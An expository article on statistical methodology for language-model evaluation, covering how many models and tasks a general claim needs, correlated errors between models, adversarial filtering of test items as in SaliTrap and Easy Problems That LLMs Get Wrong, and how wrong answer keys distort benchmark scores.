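None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026. If one of those models answers "drive" in every run, it will be hard to know why, because the riddle and its answer have been widely posted online since February.

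## How many models must be tested before a finding is about language models?

A finding about language models in general needs models that represent a defined population and enough different tasks, so no number of models is enough on its own. For example, if ten models all fail the same riddle, that is good evidence about the riddle but weak evidence about anything else.

The sentence "language models fail the car-wash question" can express three different claims.

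| Claim about | Example | Are the models a sample? |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all 20 of Jo's runs without extra instructions | No |
| The models tested | 42 of the 53 models in Opper's test failed the first time | No |
| Language models as a class | Most language models would fail | Yes |

Only the claim about the class covers models that nobody tested, including some that don't exist yet.

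### Ten failures out of ten

Suppose that a share f of the models in some population fail the question, where "fail" means giving the wrong answer in most of 20 runs. Ten independently drawn models will all fail with probability f¹⁰. By the convention used earlier for clean records, the result rules out any share that would make it less than 5% likely, so

lower limit = 0.05^(1/10) = 74%

Three failures out of three give a limit of only 37%. A limit of 95% takes 59 models, all failing.

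This is the best case, because researchers don't choose language models at random, and it isn't clear what population they would draw from. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses this problem for research on models' inner workings, where researchers struggle to say which population the models they study represent. One public leaderboard lists more than 2,000 models, but they are open models, so a random sample of ten would leave out the commercial models that most people use.

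Evaluators can avoid generalizing from a sample of models by defining a small population and testing all of it, such as the best public model from each of seven companies on a given date. The result has no sampling error from the choice of models, but it goes out of date when one of the companies releases a new model. Evaluators can also limit their claims to the models they tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) takes this approach, which is sensible for a study of three models. It treats questions and prompts as random samples but models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to others.

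### Do different models make different mistakes?

Related models add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. If the ten models are two versions each of five models, and both versions always behave alike, the result is equivalent to five failures out of five, and the limit drops from 74% to 55%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on another, Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. Picking wrong options at random would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of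 the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Testing both models would therefore provide little more evidence about language models in general than testing one.

Random picking is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of the wrong answers and two others attract 15% each, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong option on 53.5% of the questions they both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the overlap between two models' failures averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, which is above chance but much lower than the raw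 agreement suggests.

Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to those of a Gemma model from Google than to those of a smaller Qwen model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives the typical correlation for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

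Models can also make similar errors because a question misleads all of them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up or calculate exactly. Across 529 questions, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the design-effect formula, averaging 30 answers with this correlation gives as much information as averaging about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers cannot raise that figure above 1.7. Repeated answers to the same question varied independently around each model's usual error, so the correlation came from questions that pushed different models in the same direction.

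Researchers need to test less closely related models if the ones in their study share an ancestor, but they need more questions if the existing ones mislead every model.

Unanimous errors are also a reason to check the answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, but a faulty key would produce the same pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their own key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible labelling errors, too few to explain most of the correlation.

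### Tasks are a sample too

Psychologists ran into the same problem with people and words, which Herbert H. Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) explain his argument in *Can We Count on LLMs?* with a thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter draws a random set of each, and the nouns happen to be easier. Another draws different sets, and the verbs happen to be easier. Each can test hundreds of people, get a highly significant result and repeat it with new people and the same words. Both results are true of the words used, but they contradict each other as claims about nouns and verbs in general.

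Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4. They gave it 500 random lists of 20 words, each made up of "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared in each list. It was right 48.2% of the time, and the usual margin of error was 4.4 points. When they put the list before the question, the score rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. The margin of error accounted for the random choice of lists, but not for how the question was worded or which two words the lists contained.

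In a crossed design, every participant responds to every stimulus, or every model answers every task. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that both the participants and the stimuli are then samples, and that ignoring either one can produce far too many false positives. For the average score of M models on n tasks with K runs each,

variance = model variance ÷ M + task variance ÷ n + interaction variance ÷ Mn + run variance ÷ MnK

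The interaction variance measures how much better some tasks suit some models than others. The table uses invented variances of 0.03 for models, 0.08 for tasks, 0.06 for the interaction and 0.08 for runs. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when the average score is 50%.

| Tasks | Models | Runs each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 14.3 |
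| 12 | 3 | 100 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 12 | Unlimited | 1 | 8.2 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 4.3 |

Testing more models on only 12 tasks soon stops making the estimate more precise, as does adding tasks when there are only three models. Someone who makes claims only about the three tested models can leave the variance between models out of the error estimate.

Westfall, Judd and Kenny conclude in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that with a limited set of stimuli, even an unlimited number of participants usually can't guarantee that a study will detect a real effect. Their example is the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Almost all of that research used one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

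The same limit applies to a study of language models. Suppose a distracting sentence lowers scores by 10 points on average, but the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with unlimited models, a study would detect the effect only a little more than half the time with 12 tasks, and about 94% of the time with 30.

Repeated runs are still useful in a crossed design because they separate interactions between factors from chance. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, with one score for each combination. Its data therefore can't show whether an unusual result for one model, benchmark and language is a real peculiarity or noise.

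### The mixed model from NIST

Statisticians usually analyse crossed designs with a mixed model, which estimates fixed and random sources of variation together. Keller and colleagues fitted one to the answers of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

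The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The statistical model treats question difficulties as random draws from a population, so it can estimate generalized accuracy. Its confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond were narrower than those from simple averages, but it requires more assumptions.

Chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, so an author's sense of which tasks are hard may be a poor guide when choosing a varied set.

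The analysis also divided the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. They answered each penguin question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. The second difference largely follows from the first, because the total variance of a right-or-wrong answer is fixed at a given average score. The penguin score therefore depends more on which questions the test contains, while repeated runs would do more to reduce the noise in the Formal Fallacies score.

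The published results give an accuracy for each of the 22 models. Fitting a mixed-effects model doesn't make those 22 models a random sample of language models.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models on a very simple puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. The main experiment used four pairs of numbers and several sets of instructions, with at least 30 runs of each combination.

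*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, the reviewed version published in a journal in January 2026, found that most of the conventional models averaged below 40%, and some, such as Command R+, never got the puzzle right. GPT-4o did best at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. Each figure comes from 60 runs, and a score of 0 out of 60 has a Wilson interval of 0% to 6%, so chance can't explain the difference.

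Three control puzzles kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle. Models that nearly always failed the original did well on the controls, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. The most likely remaining explanation is that they left Alice out when counting her brother's sisters.

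This is strong evidence about particular models, but the preprint's full title refers to a "Complete Reasoning Breakdown". The reviewed paper more cautiously claims a generalization deficit in most leading models, and names the lack of diversity in the puzzle's variations as a key limitation.

That limitation is serious. The researchers allowed numbers from 1 to 7, which makes 49 possible pairs, but the main experiment used only four. As an estimate of performance on other pairs, GPT-4's score of 48% has a standard error of roughly 20 points. Versions about friends, colleagues and larger families also produced large fluctuations, but the answer to all of them is still some number plus one. Nezhurina and colleagues note that models such as GPT-4o did well on the 100 arithmetic templates in GSM-Symbolic. The Alice puzzle therefore shows that a model can fail badly on a simple problem, but not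 that such failures are common.

### Did newer models solve it?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved it almost every time. But it did badly on a similar version about Alice and Bob that was not yet public at its release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into its training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original and got the same pattern. This shows that a leak could have this effect but doesn't establish that one occurred, and a month is not much time for a puzzle to enter a model's training data.

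The researchers also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on the version about friends. The table compares the results with standard benchmark scores. All eight models also scored 89% or more on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 58.8% |
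| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 49.0% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 53.7% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 0.3% |

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks are unsuitable for detecting this kind of weakness. The last row supports them, since the model solves most graduate-level science questions but almost never the puzzle. But the benchmarks still have some predictive value here, as the rank correlation between GPQA-Diamond and the puzzle is 0.43, or 0.75 without that one model. Eight models are too few to settle the question, and these aren't independent, because at least six are DeepSeek's R1 or models trained on reasoning written by R1 models.

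Two closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the friends puzzle and two harder ones, with only weak fluctuations, although the paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models that fluctuated strongly. The researchers can't rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training. All the models compared date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models still have this weakness.

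### More models, more false alarms

If nine equally good models are compared in pairs at the 5% level, and their scores have independent errors of the same size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 57%, which is far too high. It would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%, if the 36 comparisons were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in eight of them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 36 comparisons then needs a p-value below 0.14%, which requires a gap of about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. The Holm version used in the GSM-Symbolic rerun is slightly less strict. Fortuna and Bertalanič applied it to six ways of changing the prompts for teams of models. Giving each member of a team a different prompt seemed to help, but the improvement was no longer significant after the correction.

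*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends fitting one mixed-effects model to all the scores, treating the language models as fixed effects and the questions as random effects, and starting with a single test for any difference between the language models. A significant result shows only that at least one language model differs from the others, so claims about particular pairs need separate tests, corrected for multiple comparisons. The method is easy to misuse, and the paper reports that its first attempt specified the random effects wrongly.

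Existence claims have a similar problem. Suppose 20 models each have a 1% chance of failing any task, and a researcher gives each one 12 tasks. The chance of at least one failure among the 240 answers is 91%. The failure would be real, but much less surprising than if the researcher had tried only one model on one task. Readers therefore need to know how many models, tasks and wordings a researcher tried before finding a striking failure.

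## What happens when tasks are chosen because models fail them?

If an author keeps only the tasks that a model got wrong, the bank will exaggerate how often the model fails at that kind of task. The bank can still prove that the weakness exists, but the failure rate depends on the author's filter as well as on the model. A ranking based on the bank may also be unfair to the model that the author used for filtering.

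Authors choose questions that models fail because models solve most ordinary ones. For Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the designers rejected every question that an AI could answer at the time. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) says the low scores "were the point" and gives the first ones, from early 2025, as 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1.

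### A worked example

Suppose model A's chance of failing a task ranges evenly from 0 to 1 over a large pool of candidate tasks, so it fails about half of them. A test author runs A once on every candidate and keeps the ones it fails. If A's chance of failing a task is q, it fails that task twice in a row with probability q². The average of q² over the pool is 1/3, so A would fail about a third of the pool on both runs. The kept tasks make up about half the pool, so A fails about two-thirds of them on a second run.

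Model B is as good as A, and the two models' chances of failing have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. The tasks that both models fail make up 1/4 + 0.5/12, or 7/24, of the pool, so B fails 7/12 of the tasks that the author kept.

| Tasks | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 50% | 50% |
| Kept tasks, in the run used to choose them | 100% | 58% |
| Kept tasks, in a fresh run | 67% | 58% |

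A's drop from 100% to 67% comes from chance failures that do not recur. The gap between 67% and 58% exists because the author tuned the bank against A, so it contains more of A's weaknesses than B's. The gap between 58% and 50% exists because the kept tasks are harder for both models than the pool.

Fresh runs correct only for failures that happened by chance. If the author used a stricter rule and kept a task only when A failed it once and then failed at least three of five retests, A's failure rate on later runs would be 77%. The bank would be a more reliable list of A's weaknesses, but the failure rate would be even further from the 50% in the pool.

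### How Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap

SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 items that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, involves much heavier selection. Each item asks for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible. In one, a user lists tutoring fees and wants to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results are already out. In another, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to do the task.

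The construction has five steps:

1. Experts write seed tasks for four kinds of impossibility, and a language model generates more. Filters remove near-duplicates.
2. Language models check that the task is still impossible, that nobody can answer it without addressing the impossibility, and that it sounds like a real request.
3. A strong model, called the solver, answers the prompt, and another model judges the answer. A natural-sounding prompt that the solver fails goes forward. If the solver spots the trap, another model rewrites the prompt to hide the trap better, and the prompt goes back to step 2.
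4. The solver and judge repeat the test five times, and the prompt survives only if most of the results match the original failure.
5. The pipeline keeps up to five prompts per seed task, favouring those that caused the worst failures.

Besides filtering, the third step gives each seed task several chances to produce a prompt that fools a solver, so the final set contains unusually deceptive wordings of each trap. The item counts for the four categories imply at least 230 seed tasks.

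Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of items. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to "expose model weaknesses", not to measure everyday failure rates. They also call the failure "pervasive", which is true in the sense that every model tested fails many of these items, but the scores can't show that such failures are common in ordinary conversations.

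The scores also depend on a strict definition of success. A model fails if it notices the impossibility but does the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers and passed in 27.1%, so if the test only required noticing the problem, the same answers would have scored at least 71%.

### The solvers were also in the ranking

According to an appendix, the solvers were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took turns. They ranked first, second, eighth and fifth, respectively. Choosing tasks because these models failed them should have lowered their scores compared with those of the other eight models. Some gaps in the ranking are small enough for this to matter. For example, DeepSeek-R1 is only 0.1 points behind Kimi-K2, which was not a solver.

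Opus 4.7 came first despite this handicap, but it may have benefited from also generating and rewriting prompts and judging the solvers' answers during construction. Wu and colleagues say they used no ranked models as backup judges, to avoid self-evaluation bias, but their main judge was a ranked model.

Some evidence suggests that the bank is not tuned very narrowly against Opus 4.7. MiniMax-M2.7 failed about 97% of the items that Opus failed, compared with 91% of all items. Wu and colleagues call Opus's failures the most idiosyncratic among the 12 models because they overlap least with other models' failures. They measure overlap by dividing the number of items both models failed by the number at least one failed. Opus failed only about half as many items as MiniMax, so the overlap between the two could be at most 0.50, and it was 0.47.

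In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues again selected cases that models had failed. They took the answers in which four models had noticed a trap but complied, and asked the same models again with prompts that drew attention to the impossibility. Between 60% and 99% of the new answers passed, which they interpret as evidence that the models already had the relevant knowledge. But they did not also rerun these cases with the original prompts. In the worked example, a third of failures become successes when the same prompt is run again. Chance is unlikely to explain the rates above 90%, but it could explain part of the 60% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved with a mild hint.

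### Thirty easy questions

Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, used a much weaker filter. They included a question if it seemed easy for an average adult, fitted one of their categories and was failed by at least one of seven models. If each question were equally likely to be failed by each model, and that likelihood were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, this rule would remove only an eighth of the candidates and raise the average failure rate from 50% to 56%. Most of the selection probably happened earlier, when Williams and Huckle looked for questions in areas where models were known to be weak and asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest puzzles it might get wrong.

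One of its suggestions led to a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and may then switch. In the usual puzzle, the host first opens a losing door, which makes switching the better choice. In this version, the host opens no door, so switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus responded as if this were the usual puzzle and recommended switching.

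GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 38%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 55%. Claude 3 Opus scored 35%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro came last with 16%. The three-point gap between the top two models, on 30 questions, does not support either of Williams and Huckle's conclusions. They credit GPT-4 Turbo with "markedly more robust logical reasoning", and they suggest that Claude 3 Opus, which had beaten it on many standard tests, illustrates the danger of focusing too much on known benchmarks.

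Fourteen people who took the questions as an online quiz averaged 86%. They scored far higher than the models, but the questions were filtered only against the models. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of a pool correctly and make unrelated mistakes. On the questions the model failed, the person will still score 80% and the model zero. Keeping only the questions the person failed would reverse the result. The weaker filter in this study would have had a much smaller effect, but the search for known weak spots biased the comparison in the same direction.

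Nobody seems to have published a full rescoring of the 30 questions with current models. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (Pedro, May 2025) reports that most models without step-by-step reasoning still struggled with many of them. One question asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers, each with two sisters. A voice version of GPT-4o gave the wrong answer, two, after an exchange of greetings, and the right answer, one, when Pedro asked the question straight away. Each result comes from a single conversation, so the greeting may not have caused the error.

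Other tests found similar weaknesses in reasoning models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models still failed simplified versions of famous puzzles. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), changing one phrase in an elementary problem could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

Scores on a similar but larger set of trick questions have since risen sharply. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 questions on which o1-preview scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%, and the top listed model is now Claude Fable, at 81.9%. The human baseline is 83.7%, but it comes from only nine people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about ten points, that average has a standard error of more than three points, so the remaining 1.8-point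 gap could easily be due to chance.

### Are the questions easy for people?

Authors often assume that people would find their questions easy. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 trap questions meant to be trivial for people, but acknowledges that it has no formal human baseline. All eight models failed three of the questions in every run. Without human answers, it is hard to tell whether those three questions reveal a weakness the models share or are flawed. SaliTrap has the same problem on a larger scale, since all 12 models failed 207 of its items and Wu and colleagues tested no people.

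*Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) reports that people averaged 70.1% on its mixture of trivial and harder questions, though the researchers had expected around 90%. People's wrong answers were often the same as the models' or very similar.

A human baseline can also be wrong. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) used deliberately simple prompts to compare seven models' understanding with people's. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examined that comparison and concluded that it overestimated people and underestimated models. Both people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invited a reasonable inference beyond the literal text. A fair baseline therefore needs people who didn't help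 write the questions, and the same prompts and scoring rules for people and models.

### Filtering concentrates bad items

Several of the 30 questions have more than one defensible answer. One asks for the best way to find the fastest of six horses. Williams and Huckle gave full marks for racing all six together and gave GPT-4 Turbo zero for proposing a series of races. Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, objects that many of the questions are subjective, including this one and a request for a sentence without any words that appear in the Bible. Another question asks how quickly four people with one torch can cross a rickety bridge. It leaves out the classic puzzle's limit of two people at a time, so the intended answer is presumably the slowest walker's ten minutes. But someone could reasonably take "very old and rickety" to mean they shouldn't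 all cross together.

Williams and Huckle also let the models ask clarifying questions, and answered them before asking for a solution. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 38% to 52%, and Llama 3 70B's from 27% to 47%. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from unclear wording, although the answers could also have given the models hints.

Keeping only the items a model fails makes such problems more common. Suppose 5% of the candidate items have a wrong answer key and the program always marks the model wrong on those. If the model fails 10% of the sound items, the kept set will contain 9.5 sound items for every 5 faulty ones, so about a third of it will be faulty. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound items, almost three-quarters will be faulty. An audit of the failures, like Li's, therefore matters more as the filtering model improves.

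The author's theory of the skill can also distort a bank, even when every key is correct. One of SaliTrap's navigation items describes a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, about the strength of a hospital MRI scanner, over a radius of two kilometres. It lists the prices of compasses and failed GPS devices and asks for the cheapest effective plan. The keyed answer is that a compass won't work. A model that recommended a map and landmarks would give useful advice, but it would pass under SaliTrap's definition only if it identified the impossibility the author had in mind.

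### The argument over adversarial collection

In adversarial collection, people or programs deliberately look for items that a particular model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), paid annotators tried to write examples that a model would misclassify but another person would classify correctly. The task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one statement follows from another. The annotators were not experts, but they were very good at finding weaknesses, and training on their examples improved results on existing tests. This is a good reason to use adversarial collection to find and repair weaknesses.

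Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing examples because current models fail them is a poor basis for measurement, and that such examples are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering out the examples a model gets right can remove every test of a skill it has mastered, even if the skill is essential to the task. A new model can also score better by making different mistakes instead of fewer, because the filter has removed the examples that would reveal those mistakes.

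Bowman and Dahl's alternative is expensive. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples, and from 98% to 98.1% about a hundred times as many. They calculate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions. Removing easy items is tempting because items that every model solves don't help distinguish between models. Bowman and Dahl also see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people look for valid examples that several systems fail and compare how hard these are to find for each system. Such competitions treat the systems equally, whereas an ordinary filter targets only one.

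In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models and four datasets to test the effects of filtering. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, discarded the items that most of the classifiers got right, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

On MNLI, an inference test with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, partly because the scores were now so close together. When Phang and colleagues filtered the items with a given pretrained model, that model fell several places, unless it was one of the weakest and already near the bottom. They had trained the tested version separately from the one used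 for filtering, so chance failures in a single run cannot explain the drop.

Items on which human annotators disagreed were also more likely to remain after filtering, especially when the filtering model was strong. This fits the calculation about faulty answer keys, though Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just hard.

*Adversarial NLI* showed signs of the same unfairness. On the two rounds that annotators wrote to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Phang and colleagues caution that there were too few such datasets for strong conclusions. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary model to measure how hard a dataset is.

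### How to get a usable failure rate

The simplest precaution is to discard the answers used for selection and score every model on fresh runs. To rank models fairly, the author can leave out the solver. If there are several solvers, as in SaliTrap, the author could instead rank the models separately on each solver's items, leaving that solver out.

Estimating a failure rate for the candidate pool requires tasks that weren't selected because models failed them. The author can set aside a random sample before running any model on the candidates, and keep every task in it however models perform. With 100 unrelated tasks, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. The estimate applies only to the author's pool, which may not resemble users' requests.

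Publishing the rejected tasks along with the first-run results serves the same purpose, because the share of all candidates that the solver failed estimates its failure rate on the pool. This should be easy with SaliTrap's pipeline, because the first candidate for each seed task is the original prompt. The solvers' results on those prompts would show how often the traps worked before the pipeline rewrote them to be more deceptive. Readers could also check whether the rejected tasks had anything in common, such as a skill that the solver had mastered.

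None of these steps shows how much the results depend on the author, and neither does adding more tasks by the same author. To measure that, a second person has to write tasks from a description of the skill, without seeing the first author's tasks or any model's answers. If a model fails 60% of one author's unfiltered tasks and 20% of the other's, the description probably covers two different skills, or one author writes much trickier questions.

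## What do broad benchmarks support, and where does size not help?

A broad benchmark can show, to within a point or two, how often a model correctly answers questions like the ones in it, and which of two similar models does better. It can also cover far more kinds of task than one author could write by hand. But if the questions, the answer key or the scoring are flawed, adding more questions of the same sort shrinks the error bar without correcting the score.

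A larger benchmark gives much more precise scores and can cover more kinds of task. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 7.3 points on 30 unrelated items and 0.6 points on 5,000. By Miller's formula for comparing two models, the smallest detectable difference is about 34 points with 30 items and less than 3 points with 5,000. A benchmark of 5,000 items can also include 25 task families with 200 items each.

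### When 5% of the answer keys are wrong

Suppose a model can solve 90% of a large supply of problems, but 5% of the answer keys are wrong. The model has to write its own answers, so it almost never matches a wrong key by chance and scores zero on those items. Its expected score is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. On a 5,000-item test the standard error is 0.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84.5% to 86.5%, well below the true 90%.

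The typical distance between the score and the truth combines both kinds of error:

typical error = √(systematic error² + standard error²)

| Items | Standard error | Systematic error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 500, all keys correct | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Going from 5,000 items to 50,000 barely reduces the typical error. A random sample of just 45 items with correct answer keys would also have a typical error of 4.5 points. This supports checking items, but not using hand-picked banks, because those aren't random samples.

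Faulty keys distort comparisons between models less, as long as they affect both models in the same way. If a second model can solve 85% of the problems, it will score 80.75%, and the first model's lead shrinks only from 5 points to 4.75. But faulty keys can reverse a ranking when they match a common mistake. Suppose a strong model solves 96% of the sound items and a weaker one 94%, and the weaker model gives the key's wrong answer on 60% of the faulty items, while the strong one never does. The strong model then scores 91.2% and the weaker one 92.3%, and a bigger test with the same share of faulty items would make this wrong ranking more statistically significant.

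### How many keys are wrong in practice?

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined questions from 15 popular tests. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Their counts of bad questions are minimums, because this method misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the answer key.

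Of the 300 questions checked in GSM8K, the arithmetic test behind GSM-Symbolic, 27 were faulty. Most of these had no clear answer, such as a problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. Three BIG-bench tasks had a much lower rate, with nine faulty questions in 600. On most of the 15 tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults in the test.

The noise also hid real weaknesses. When asked for the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Readers would miss this pattern in a score of 95% if they assumed that bad labelling caused the missing 5%.

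Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report what the GSM8K errors did to one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom before the correction and second from the top after it. When most models score in the nineties, a few dozen questions are enough to do this. (Both papers put the share of faulty GSM8K questions at about 5%, but their own counts are closer to 9%: 27 of 300 in one and 88 of 997 in the other.)

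A much worse case is FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning that pairs English sentences with formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers with training in logic check all 275 entries in one part of the test. The reviewers judged that 42.5% of the entries had an incorrect formula. The labels that state whether a conclusion follows had a lower error rate of 8.4%, so the effect on an evaluation depends on whether it uses the formulas or the labels.

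Three models then translated the sentences into formulas, and the researchers scored them against the old and the corrected keys.

| Model | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% |

Gemma led GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points with the original answer key, which could easily be chance on 275 items, and by 12.7 points with the corrected key. The errors had hidden most of the difference because the strongest model lost the most points to right answers marked wrong. The models also received a corrected vocabulary for the formulas in the second test, so some of the gain may come from clearer questions.

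Errors also spread from one test to the next. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to agree with the key on a sound item, and less likely to when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to each item and flagged the 874 that fitted the wrong-key pattern better. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, as judged mostly by GPT-5.4 rather than a person. Those figures imply that 6% to 7% of the items they analysed were faulty or debatable.

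Some of the errors originated in GSM8K and reappeared in later benchmarks that had borrowed its questions, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse data from existing ones.

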